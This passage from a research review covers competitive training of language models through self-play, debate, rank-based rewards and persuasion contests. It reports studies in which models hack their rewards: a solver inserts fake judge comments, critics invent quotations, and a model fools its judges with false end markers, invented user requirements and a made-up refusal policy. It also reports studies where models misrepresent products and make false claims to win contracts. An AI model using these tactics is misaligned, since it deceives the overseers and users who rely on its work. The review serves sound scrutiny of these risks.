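A follow-up, *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), makes rivalry look less important. A language model wrote 26 new zero-sum games, and a second model independently programmed each one to check that the rules worked as described. Qwen3-32B then played the games against itself. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, first learned to copy this play, then trained by self-play. The table gives the smaller model's average on 13 benchmarks, a different set from SPIRAL's.

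| What the model copied | After copying | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.5% | – |
| Moves from the games, without the reasoning | 28.8% | – |
| SPIRAL's three games | 60.6% | 62.5% |
| Reasoning problems that were not games | 60.8% | – |
| The larger set of games | 62.5% | 64.9% |

Most of the gain came from training the model to copy games played by others, which involves no reward for winning. Self-play after this copying added only 0.3 to 2.8 points across four models. Copying the moves without the written reasoning made the model much worse, which suggests that the reasoning was the useful part. Training on ordinary reasoning problems worked about as well as training on SPIRAL's games.

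SPIRAL's comparison, in which self-play clearly beat copying, seems to contradict this. One possible explanation is that both methods teach a base model to reason at length, so whichever comes first produces most of the improvement. Results also vary between models. For Mistral-Nemo, copying SPIRAL's games lowered the average from 43.1% to 42.7%, while copying the non-game problems raised it to 53.7%.

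Training on a wider variety of games helped more consistently. With the amount of training data held constant, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 59.1% with four families of games and 63.5% with 23. For this model, the larger set's advantage over SPIRAL's three games came mainly from better results in mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute this to the arithmetic in the new betting and trading games.

More games cause a problem for SPIRAL's baselines, because a running average is unreliable for a game that the model has played only a few times. Li and colleagues replaced it with

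$$b=\frac{K\bar y+4m}{K+4},$$

where $\bar y$ is the average result of $K$ other plays of the same game from the same seat in the current batch, and $m$ is a prediction based on the rules and size of the game. With five plays of each game, $K$ is 4 and the two estimates count equally. SPIRAL's baselines raised the average on the larger set of games only from 62.5% to 62.7%, and the scores then fell well below their starting point for most of the training.

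Cooperative games may also help. *MARSHAL* (2025) describes self-play on both cooperative and competitive games and reports better performance when models work together in general multi-agent systems. Because the training mixes the two kinds of game, we can't credit the improvement to competition alone.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Many tasks have no rules that determine who did best. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game for questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Self-play trains the agents to win.

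Debate is meant to narrow a large disagreement to one small enough for a judge to check. Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps, and the judge can check only one step. The judge asks both for the intermediate result after step 512. If their answers match, the disagreement arises in the second half; otherwise, it arises in the first. Halving the calculation ten times in this way leaves one step, which the judge can check.

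Irving and colleagues draw an analogy with complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time who evaluates answers directly can settle questions in NP, whose answers have short proofs. With perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, which is thought to be much larger than NP. They also tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, using a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents tried to convince it.

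In the calculation above, the honest debater has to know the correct intermediate results. The original theory assumed that this debater could simulate an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater can succeed with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many.

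Most real arguments do not divide so neatly. Debate then depends on the hypothesis, stated in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), that lies are easier to refute than the truth when both sides argue as well as possible. We can express this through the judge's accuracy. Let $p$ be the probability that the judge picks the correct answer when two equally skilled debaters argue opposite sides. With a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, the average rewards are

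$$\text{truth: } 2p-1,\qquad \text{lie: } 1-2p.$$

A debater that can choose its side therefore does better by arguing for the truth only if $p$ is above one half. Even then, it does better by lying on any question where the judge usually chooses the wrong answer. For training to encourage honesty, $p$ also has to stay high as the debaters become more persuasive.

### Debates about stories the judge has not read

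In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two models a science-fiction story and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story but could see quotations, which a program checked against the text. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

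| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

Each debater generated up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model selected the one to use. This made the debaters more persuasive without training them. As they became more persuasive, the one defending the correct answer gained a larger advantage, so the judge became more accurate. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate because they had no opponent to contradict them.

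Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a language model to debate against itself. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches. The researchers played out the rest of the debate from both and trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side. This training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, although the judge did not learn from these debates. Training consultants, which try to persuade the judge without an opponent, brought no such improvement.

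They also tested stronger versions of consultancy to find out why debate worked:

- With one consultant, the judge was right 68% of the time.
- Averaging separate judgments of two consultants with opposite answers gave 72%.
- Showing the judge both consultants' speeches together gave 75%.
- A real debate, in which the speakers could answer each other, gave 77%.

The judge was just as accurate after one-round debates, in which nobody could reply, so most of the benefit came from hearing both sides. This fits poorly with the original argument, which relies on debaters exposing each other's errors.

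Competition affected what the models learned. After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. An opponent makes unsupported claims riskier, since the judge can compare them with better-supported ones. Debaters that did well with the judge used in training also did well with a different one (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had learned what impressed one judge.

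### When the judge can see everything

In both experiments the debaters had evidence that the judge lacked, so debate may have helped mainly by revealing it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested debate on other tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

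*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes experiments in which one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. Under the main instructions, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no significant difference for the other two pairs.

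In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critique. In the others, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked far less once it had a critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Rebuttals again made no measurable difference.

Human judges have benefited too, though less clearly than in the story experiments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a correct belief about the general topic and half with a false one. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, while a single consultant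 did not improve it.

With $p=0.576$, a truthful debater would receive an average reward of only 0.15 per debate, compared with 0.76 with Khan and colleagues' human judges. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

### Training a solver against a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained one model both to solve hard mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions. A weaker model, which stayed fixed during training, judged each solution eight times. The solver earned the fraction $r$ of judgements that accepted the solution, and the critic earned $1-r$. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

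Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed close to the peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. In preliminary tests, a critic that did not learn gave no benefit. This is better evidence that an improving rival helps than SPIRAL's results with fixed opponents.

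But the critic also learned to manipulate the judge. With no word limit, it soon won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, because the judge was biased towards length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. The critic often conceded early in training that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions.

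Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic began inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. When the solver was allowed to reply, accuracy recovered almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. Rebuttals therefore seem to matter more when the judge is weak. However, the solver's replies also became full of capital letters and accusations.

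The solver can get better at mathematics even while the critic learns to persuade the judge with misleading arguments. In a related experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, the solver became more accurate although the critic was winning with spurious objections. This is probably because training favours the solutions that score best relative to the others. If the critic attacks every solution equally harshly, correct ones can still score slightly higher.

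### What makes the truth the easier way to win

A debater can win by persuading the judge, whereas a poker player can bluff an opponent into folding but can't change the value of the cards. A judge that isn't updated during training is a fixed target, like the frozen version of KataGo. Competition improves reasoning if being right is the easiest way to win. Otherwise, it may improve only persuasion.

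Kenton and colleagues instructed a solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but training overrode the instruction because correct solutions won more often. They also used the correct answers to train critics. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions learned to do this accurately, but one rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. A debater may therefore recognize the correct answer and still struggle to convince the judge of it.

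Designers can make lying harder by checking quotations, limiting the length of arguments and choosing judges that verify claims. They have tested these measures mostly on questions with known answers, where they can tell when a debater is fooling the judge. The truth may have less of an advantage on other questions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that true claims had a smaller advantage over false ones when language models argued for them than when people did. People who were unsure of their answer were as easily persuaded of a falsehood as of the truth. The models in that study had no opponent, so it did not test debate, but it does show how much debate depends on the opponent's ability to expose a lie. Without known answers, developers could not tell from the reward alone whether the opponent had exposed one.

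## Language models rewarded for outranking their own other answers

Developers more often train language models without an opponent than by having them debate one. The model writes several alternative answers to the same question, and the training algorithm compares them. Whether this amounts to competition depends on how the designers calculate the reward.

### What subtracting the average does

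The usual method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). An older method used a second network to estimate how well the model would normally do. As *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) explains, GRPO replaces that estimate with the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt. If answer $i$ earns $r_i$, and the group has average $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$, the answer's advantage is

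$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}.$$

Suppose a program checks four answers to a mathematics problem and scores them 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes the two correct answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely.

These numbers add up to zero, but the answers are not competing. To see why, let $\bar r_{-i}$ be the average of the other answers in a group of $n$. Then

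$$r_i-\bar r=\frac{n-1}{n}\,(r_i-\bar r_{-i}).$$

For a correct answer in the example, this is $\frac34(1-\frac13)=0.5$. The model writes each answer separately, so answer $i$ can't affect $\bar r_{-i}$, the average reward of the others. Subtracting that average lowers the reward for every possible answer $i$ by the same amount, so the differences between those rewards stay the same. The average is therefore only a baseline, and the best policy is still to be correct every time.

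When answers are either right or wrong, dividing by $s$ changes the size of the update but not its direction. A correct answer gets +1.73 if it is the only correct one of the four and +0.58 if three are correct. The answers affect one another's credit in this limited way, and *STAR-GRPO* (2026) points out that one undeserved reward can distort the credit the others get. If a judge wrongly accepted a third answer in the example, the two correct ones would drop from +1 to +0.58.

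### Win rates turn it into a competition

Designers can instead reward each answer for the share of the others that it beats, according to a judge that is usually another language model:

$$w_i=\frac{\text{number of other answers that answer } i \text{ beats}}{n-1}.$$

If the judge ranks four answers in a clear order, their rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The judge compares the four answers in six pairs, so there are always six wins to share and the average reward is one half. The rewards don't change if every answer improves equally.

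Training can still improve the model. Suppose it writes a good answer with probability $p$ and a poor one otherwise, that good answers always beat poor ones, and that equal answers split the point. Against a random rival, the expected rewards are

$$\text{good: } 1-\frac p2,\qquad \text{poor: } \frac{1-p}{2}.$$

A good answer scores on average half a point more than a bad one, whatever the probability $p$ that the model gives a good answer, so training keeps pushing $p$ towards 1. The model's average win rate against itself stays at one half, as in other forms of self-play. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore judged their models' progress in *Tournament-GRPO* by outside tests rather than by the training reward.

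Ranking can also change which policy is best, because it doesn't account for the size of a win. Suppose a cautious approach always produces an answer worth 6 points, while a bold one produces an answer worth 7 points 60% of the time and 0 otherwise. The cautious approach has the higher average, 6 points to 4.2, but the bold one wins 60% of their matches, so training on win rates instead of points favours the bold approach.

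### Why researchers prefer ranks

Scores are a poor training signal when answers are similar, because dividing by a small standard deviation turns a trivial difference into a full-sized update. Scores of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79 give advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO*. When they trained image generators on scores for individual images, the scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark. Training on win rates within each group substantially reduced the problem.

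In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in language models. As a model improves, its answers become more alike and their scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. When they scored the same answers repeatedly, the judge's random variation was about as large as the differences between answers. They argue that a judge is more reliable at picking the better of two answers than at scoring each one.

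Exact scores can also fail to provide a training signal. If all the answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, even if some contain much better reasoning than others.

### Three kinds of tournament

Comparing every pair of answers takes a lot of computation, since 8 answers make 28 pairs and 16 make 120. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that comparing every pair made training take about six times as long as scoring each answer separately. Three systems published between January and June 2026 use fewer comparisons.

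ArenaRL trains agents to plan trips and write research reports. Its judge sees each agent's reasoning and tool use as well as the final answer, and compares each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. Zhang and colleagues tried five formats for these comparisons, with groups of eight. The table shows the trained model's win rate against reference solutions on travel planning.

| Format | Comparisons | Win rate |
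|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| Each answer against one reference answer | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (answers with similar records meet) | about 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination (two losses and out) | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout worked almost as well as comparing all pairs. The model first writes one answer with its randomness turned off, and the judge compares the others with it. This gives a rough order, which keeps the strongest answers apart in the early rounds of the knockout. The final ranking depends mainly on how far each answer gets. With rank 0 for the winner, the reward is

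$$r_i=1-\frac{\text{rank}_i}{n-1}.$$

Tournament-GRPO, which also trains models to write research reports, runs the knockout several times with a new random draw each time. In its simplest version, an answer gets one point for each match it wins. A knockout of eight answers has seven matches, so three knockouts take 21 comparisons. The eight answers always score 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 points in each knockout. The second-best answer gets no points if it meets the best in the first round, so repeating the knockout makes the result fairer. Yang and colleagues then rescale the total points so that the top answer in each group earns 1 and the bottom one 0.

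Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Arena*, train a model on problems with known answers and hold a tournament only when all eight solutions are right or all are wrong. This happened in 43% of groups in the version that scored best. Each new solution meets the current best, median and worst of those already finished, so the whole group needs at most $1+2+3\times5=18$ comparisons. Because the solutions face different opponents, raw win rates would be unfair. The researchers instead estimate a strength $\beta$ for each solution using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that solution $i$ beats solution $j$ is

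$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

Reasoning Arena rescales the strengths to lie between 0 and 1 and uses them as rewards. It needed 455 solutions per update, while training on exact scores alone required 908 because the system discarded groups whose solutions all had the same score.

### How much ranking adds

The table compares each system with single scoring. The tests differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

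| System | Comparisons per group | All pairs would need | Single scoring | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaRL, travel planning | 30 | 120 | 16.4 | 41.8 |
| Tournament-GRPO, research reports | 21 | 28 | 42.8 | 52.3 |
| Reasoning Arena, average of six benchmarks | up to 18 | 28 | 51.3 | 53.9 |

ArenaRL's gain is the largest but the hardest to interpret. Its judge had more information than the one used for single scoring, which saw only the final answers. The same judge was one of two in the final test, which also compared answers in pairs. *Peering Through Preferences* found that models trained on rankings beat models trained on ratings when evaluators compared answers, but not when evaluators rated them. Still, the judges agreed with people in 73.9% of cases, so the gain is unlikely to come only from fitting the judge's preferences.

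Tournament-GRPO's comparison is fairer because every method used the same judge and training data. After one pass through the data, the best single-scoring method reached 42.8 and comparing all pairs reached 46.3. Tournament scores varied erratically with the number of knockouts: 42.4 with one, 51.0 with two, 52.3 with three and 46.3 with four, each from a single training run. After a second pass, the best tournament led the best single-scoring method by only 55.1 to 50.7, and the version with three knockouts had fallen to 47.8.

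Yang and colleagues also tested the models from the first pass with a judge not used in training. The four tournament versions scored 38.6 to 43.1, against 35.5 for all pairs and at most 33.5 for single scoring. The single-scoring method that had done best with the original judge fell from 42.8 to 24.2, the lowest score of any trained model, which suggests that it had overfit to that judge. Ranking reduced this problem but did not remove it, since the version with three knockouts also lost its lead.

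Reasoning Arena makes it easiest to separate the effect of ranking from other changes. Training on exact scores alone averaged 46.3. Using a judge to score answers in the tied groups one at a time raised the average to 51.3, and using a tournament instead raised it to 53.9. About two thirds of the tournament's gain therefore came from learning from tied groups at all. The remaining third may partly reflect the fact that single scoring allowed only three possible scores.

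A tournament has to produce a winner even when every answer is wrong. On one problem whose correct answer was 27, the judge preferred a solution that reached 20 from a false pattern to one that guessed 41 without support. Zhou and colleagues see this as useful credit for a structured attempt, but it could also teach a model to argue more convincingly for wrong answers.

### Better work or a more impressive answer

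An answer can outrank the others only by being better or by having features that sway the judge, because it can't interfere with them as the wrestlers and hiders did with their opponents. This also holds when the judge is a simulated customer or voter.

Some of those features can sway a judge more when it compares answers directly. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers, rewrote the lower-rated one to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering, and had the judge evaluate the pair again. The rewritten answer came out ahead in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the judge scored each answer separately. Some rewrites may have been real improvements, but in *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues also found that comparison strengthens judges' bias towards length and an authoritative tone.

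*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that GPT-4o tends to favour whichever answer comes first. Designers can largely cancel this bias by reversing or randomising the order, as all three tournament systems do in some form. Reordering doesn't correct biases about length or tone, because changing an answer's position changes neither.

Comparing answers directly seems to magnify small differences of every kind, which may explain why these findings seem to contradict the case for ranking. The effect helps when one answer is slightly better but hurts when it only sounds better. Tripathi and colleagues gave judges pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well. When rating each answer separately, the judges scored them equally in 85% to 93% of cases. When comparing them directly, the judges declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although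 they were allowed to.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, by rewarding it for how often a training judge preferred its answers to its own other answers. They then checked the results with a stronger judge. When the training judge gave its verdict immediately, the model's win rate with that judge rose, but its rating from the stronger judge fell. When the training judge reasoned first, the model did well with both judges, but only because it had learned to fool them.

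The model's answers contained false signs that the text had ended, repeated praise for themselves, and new requirements falsely attributed to the user. The answer met these requirements and its rival did not, so the judge could mark the rival down. The model thus learned to lower a rival's score without interacting with the rival, by changing the standard the judge applied to both. On a widely used benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to the 92.4% and 86.8% of OpenAI's much stronger o3.

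This problem also occurs without ranking. Models that Liu and colleagues trained on single scores learned similar tricks, such as refusing a harmless request and inventing a policy that forbade it. A model can learn a trick under either kind of reward once it has tried the trick often enough. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used a judge built to accept every answer written outside the required box. One model began exploiting this at step 150 of training, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another wrote only five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned the trick.

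### When the judge's preferences go in circles

Ranking works best if a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Language model judges often fail to do this. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's preferences, especially when it compared models of similar strength. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced more cycles. Answers sampled from one model are usually of similar quality, so tournaments between them may be particularly prone to cycles. According to *ELSPR* (2025), earlier attempts to fix the problem by rewording the judge's instructions helped little.

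Suppose answers in style A beat those in style B, B beats C, and C beats A. In a group with one answer in each style, every answer wins half its matches, so the model learns nothing from the group. If the model mostly writes A, a typical group of four might be A, A, B and C. With half a point for a tie, each A has a win rate of 1/2, B has 1/3 and C has 2/3. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of 0 for each A, −1.41 for B and +1.41 for C, so training strongly favours C. Once C becomes common, training favours B, and then A again. The model can keep changing style without improving, as can happen with self-play in rock-paper-scissors.

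If A, B and C beat one another in a cycle and a fourth answer loses to all three, the draw decides who wins a knockout, because whichever of the three meets the fourth answer in the first round goes on to win. Over repeated knockouts with new draws, the three win about equally often. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent a cycle because it gives each answer a single strength. It rates A, B and C equally when every pair is compared, but when only some pairs are compared, their estimated strengths depend on which ones.

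AlphaStar's league kept old opponents partly to stop its agents from cycling through strategies like this. The three tournament systems compare each answer only with others from the same group, so once the model abandons a style, its later answers no longer compete against it. ArenaRL does limit the model's drift by penalising it for moving too far from its starting point.

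## Language models competing for customers, votes and contracts

A judge that ranks answers can also play a shopper choosing between products or a voter choosing between candidates. Each shopper buys one product and each voter casts one vote, so a sale or vote for one answer is lost to the others. If the audience can't check the facts, a false claim may win as easily as a true one.

Researchers have studied language models competing for customers, votes and contracts in three ways: training a model's weights on the results of contests, letting a model rewrite its own instructions after a contest, and simply telling models to compete. Only the first method shows directly what a competitive reward teaches a model.

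### Two pitches and twenty shoppers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. For each task, they used 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. They instructed the models to be persuasive but faithful to the source.

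Training on sales worked as follows:

1. The model writes two pitches for the same product, reasoning before each one.
2. Twenty simulated shoppers read both pitches. GPT-4o-mini plays all of them, using a different short biography for each.
3. Each shopper writes down its thoughts and chooses one pitch.
4. The pitch that most shoppers chose becomes a training example, along with the reasoning that led to it. The researchers discard the other pitch.

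This method is called rejection fine-tuning. El and Zou also tried a second method, text feedback, which trains the model to predict the shoppers' thoughts as well. If $a$ is the product description, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the pitches, $m_y$ is the winner and $t_i$ is what shopper $i$ thought, training minimises

$$-\log \pi(m_y\mid a)\;-\;\sum_{i=1}^{20}\log \pi(t_i\mid a,m_1,m_2).$$

The first term is rejection fine-tuning. The second term is included because a shopper's comments can show which parts of a pitch worked, which can't be learned from a vote for the winning pitch alone.

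The two pitches are counterfactual rivals, like the answers that compete for rank rewards. The shoppers see both pitches but not the original description.

### Small gains and small rises in dishonesty

The table gives the share of audience choices that each trained model won against its untrained version. No improvement would be 50%.

| Task | Model | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
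| Sales | Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Sales | Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% |

GPT-4o then checked the pitches for deceptive selling, the speeches for populist phrases such as "take back", and the posts for encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts. It also checked the speeches and posts for figures that did not appear in the source, which El and Zou call disinformation. The next table gives the share of messages with each problem, and the relative change in brackets.

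| Problem | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
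| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |

Most of the rates rose, but the relative changes make some of the increases look larger than they are. Llama's 14.0% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and in two checks the trained and untrained models had the same rate, 2.54%, so the whole increase comes from the third.

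El and Zou's abstract pairs this 14.0% with a 6.3% increase in sales, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama. The version that gained 6.3 points was trained with rejection fine-tuning, and its misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The gain also measures how often shoppers preferred its pitches to the untrained model's, so it doesn't mean the model sold 6.3% more.

Rejection fine-tuning made Qwen misrepresent products more often, and every check of the trained pitches found a higher rate of misrepresentation than any check of the untrained ones. Because sales hardly improved, the cause may not be the selection of successful pitches. Perhaps fine-tuning a model on any of its own pitches makes it follow the source less closely. Training a model on randomly chosen pitches would have tested this, but the study did not include such a model.

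After text feedback, the number of Llama's social media posts with unsupported figures fell from about 80 in 1,024 to 57, even though the simulated audience liked the trained model's posts slightly more. Qwen's rose from 17 to 49, leaving both models at around 5%. Their rates also converged with a second simulated audience, described by age, education and income instead of a biography, where Qwen went from 2.70% to 4.79% and Llama from 5.86% to 5.66%. Text feedback may have moved both models towards the amount of numerical detail that GPT-4o-mini favours, which would raise or lower disinformation depending on where a model began.

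The results with the second audience are also evidence that winning does not require dishonesty. Text feedback raised Qwen's share of sales to 57.8% with this audience, while its misrepresentation rose by only 6.0%, from 1.17% to about 1.24%. Averaged over models and methods, disinformation in the election speeches did not change, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The rise in populist language is the most robust result, since it occurred for both models, with both methods and both audiences. However, populist language is not necessarily dishonest, and some voters may want it.

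### Did the false claims win the sales?

El and Zou tested 49 pairs of the pitches on 38 people. Each pair had one pitch from Llama trained with text feedback and one from the untrained model. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation. El and Zou treated every choice as independent, although each participant made about 25, so the result is somewhat less certain than their statistics indicate. It is still good evidence that the training made the pitches more appealing to people as well.

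It doesn't show that deception made them more appealing. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of this model's pitches. Even if every one of these had won all its comparisons, instead of half of them, this would have added only

$$0.026\times(100-50)=1.3$$

points to the model's share of sales, out of a gain of 5.9. Most of the improvement must have come from pitches that GPT-4o did not consider misleading. It may have missed some. In a small check, it agreed with human reviewers on 18 of 20 sales pitches, and both errors were misleading pitches that it had passed.

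The false claims were often minor. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the description did not mention. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article gave the number as at least 78. Shoppers and readers who see only the pitches or posts have no reason to penalise such claims. El and Zou note that real users might penalise invented facts because they can draw on outside knowledge.

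El and Zou also can't separate the effects of competition from those of persuasion in general, because they did not train a comparison model rewarded for the score that a shopper gives each pitch on its own. Such a model might learn the same habits. Their results support the modest conclusion that training a model to please an audience that can't check its claims can make it somewhat less accurate, depending on the model and the audience.

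### Rewriting a bid after a contest

A model can also adapt to competition without any change to its weights. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) built the Bidding Arena, where two models compete for a contract in 50 scenarios. In one, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer can build it cheaply but needs 21 days, and a senior one can build it in ten days but charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise what the client wants.

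GPT-4o plays the client and chooses a winner from what the bidders say. It also plays an auditor, which is given the bidders' true abilities and counts their false claims. After a five-round session, the first bidder, but not its opponent, reviews the conversation and the result, considers why it won or lost, and rewrites its own instructions once.

The table gives results before and after the revision. The instructions did not mention deception.

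| Model | Contracts won | Sessions with a false claim | Turns with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |

All six models made false claims in most sessions before they had revised anything, so they did not learn to lie from losing. After revising, they spread their lies over more of the conversation. The number of false claims changed much less than the win rates, rising from 3.0–3.6 per session to 3.4–3.9. The revised bids probably won for other reasons too, such as addressing each of the client's requirements directly.

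The size of the improvement is hard to interpret. The "before" figures are identical to those for bidders that made a single proposal, while the revising bidder's session lasted five rounds, so some of the change may come from the longer conversation. In single proposals, the win rates of the first and second bidders add up to no more than 12% for any model, so the client apparently turned both down most of the time, even though it was instructed to name a winner. The measures of deception are also inconsistent. A bidder that speaks only once should have the same percentage in the last two columns, because its one turn is the whole session, but the "before" percentages in those columns differ widely.

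### Advice to be honest

Ying and colleagues also gave some bidders advice before the revision. In one version, they told bidders to win by being the best option and not to lie, because being caught would ruin their reputation. In another, they encouraged deception. The basic instructions still allowed deception in these tests, which used three models and ten scenarios.

With the honest advice, Gemini won every session. But the bidders still made false claims in about 40% of their turns, and Gemini and Kimi averaged 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after a revision without advice. Ying and colleagues define this number as a count of false claims, yet they interpret the higher figure as a sign that honesty takes more rhetorical effort. The advice seems to have produced bidders that lied in fewer turns but told more lies in total, so these results are weak evidence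 of how an honest bidder would do.

Ying and colleagues then took strategies revised in one scenario and tested them in nine new scenarios. Gemini and Qwen won all nine after being advised to deceive, while Qwen won 67% after being advised to be honest. Bidders with unrevised strategies won 11% to 22%. The researchers conclude that deception transfers better to new tasks. That may be true, but in all the new tasks the client could not check what the bidders said, which is what makes a general habit of lying useful.

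### Is lying evolutionarily stable?

Ying and colleagues go further and describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy. For lying to be stable, an honest bidder that enters a market full of liars must do worse than they do. Suppose two equally skilled liars each win half their contests, and a liar beats an honest bidder with probability $q$. The honest newcomer wins $1-q$ of its contests, so lying is stable if

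$$1-q<\frac12,\qquad\text{or } q>\frac12.$$

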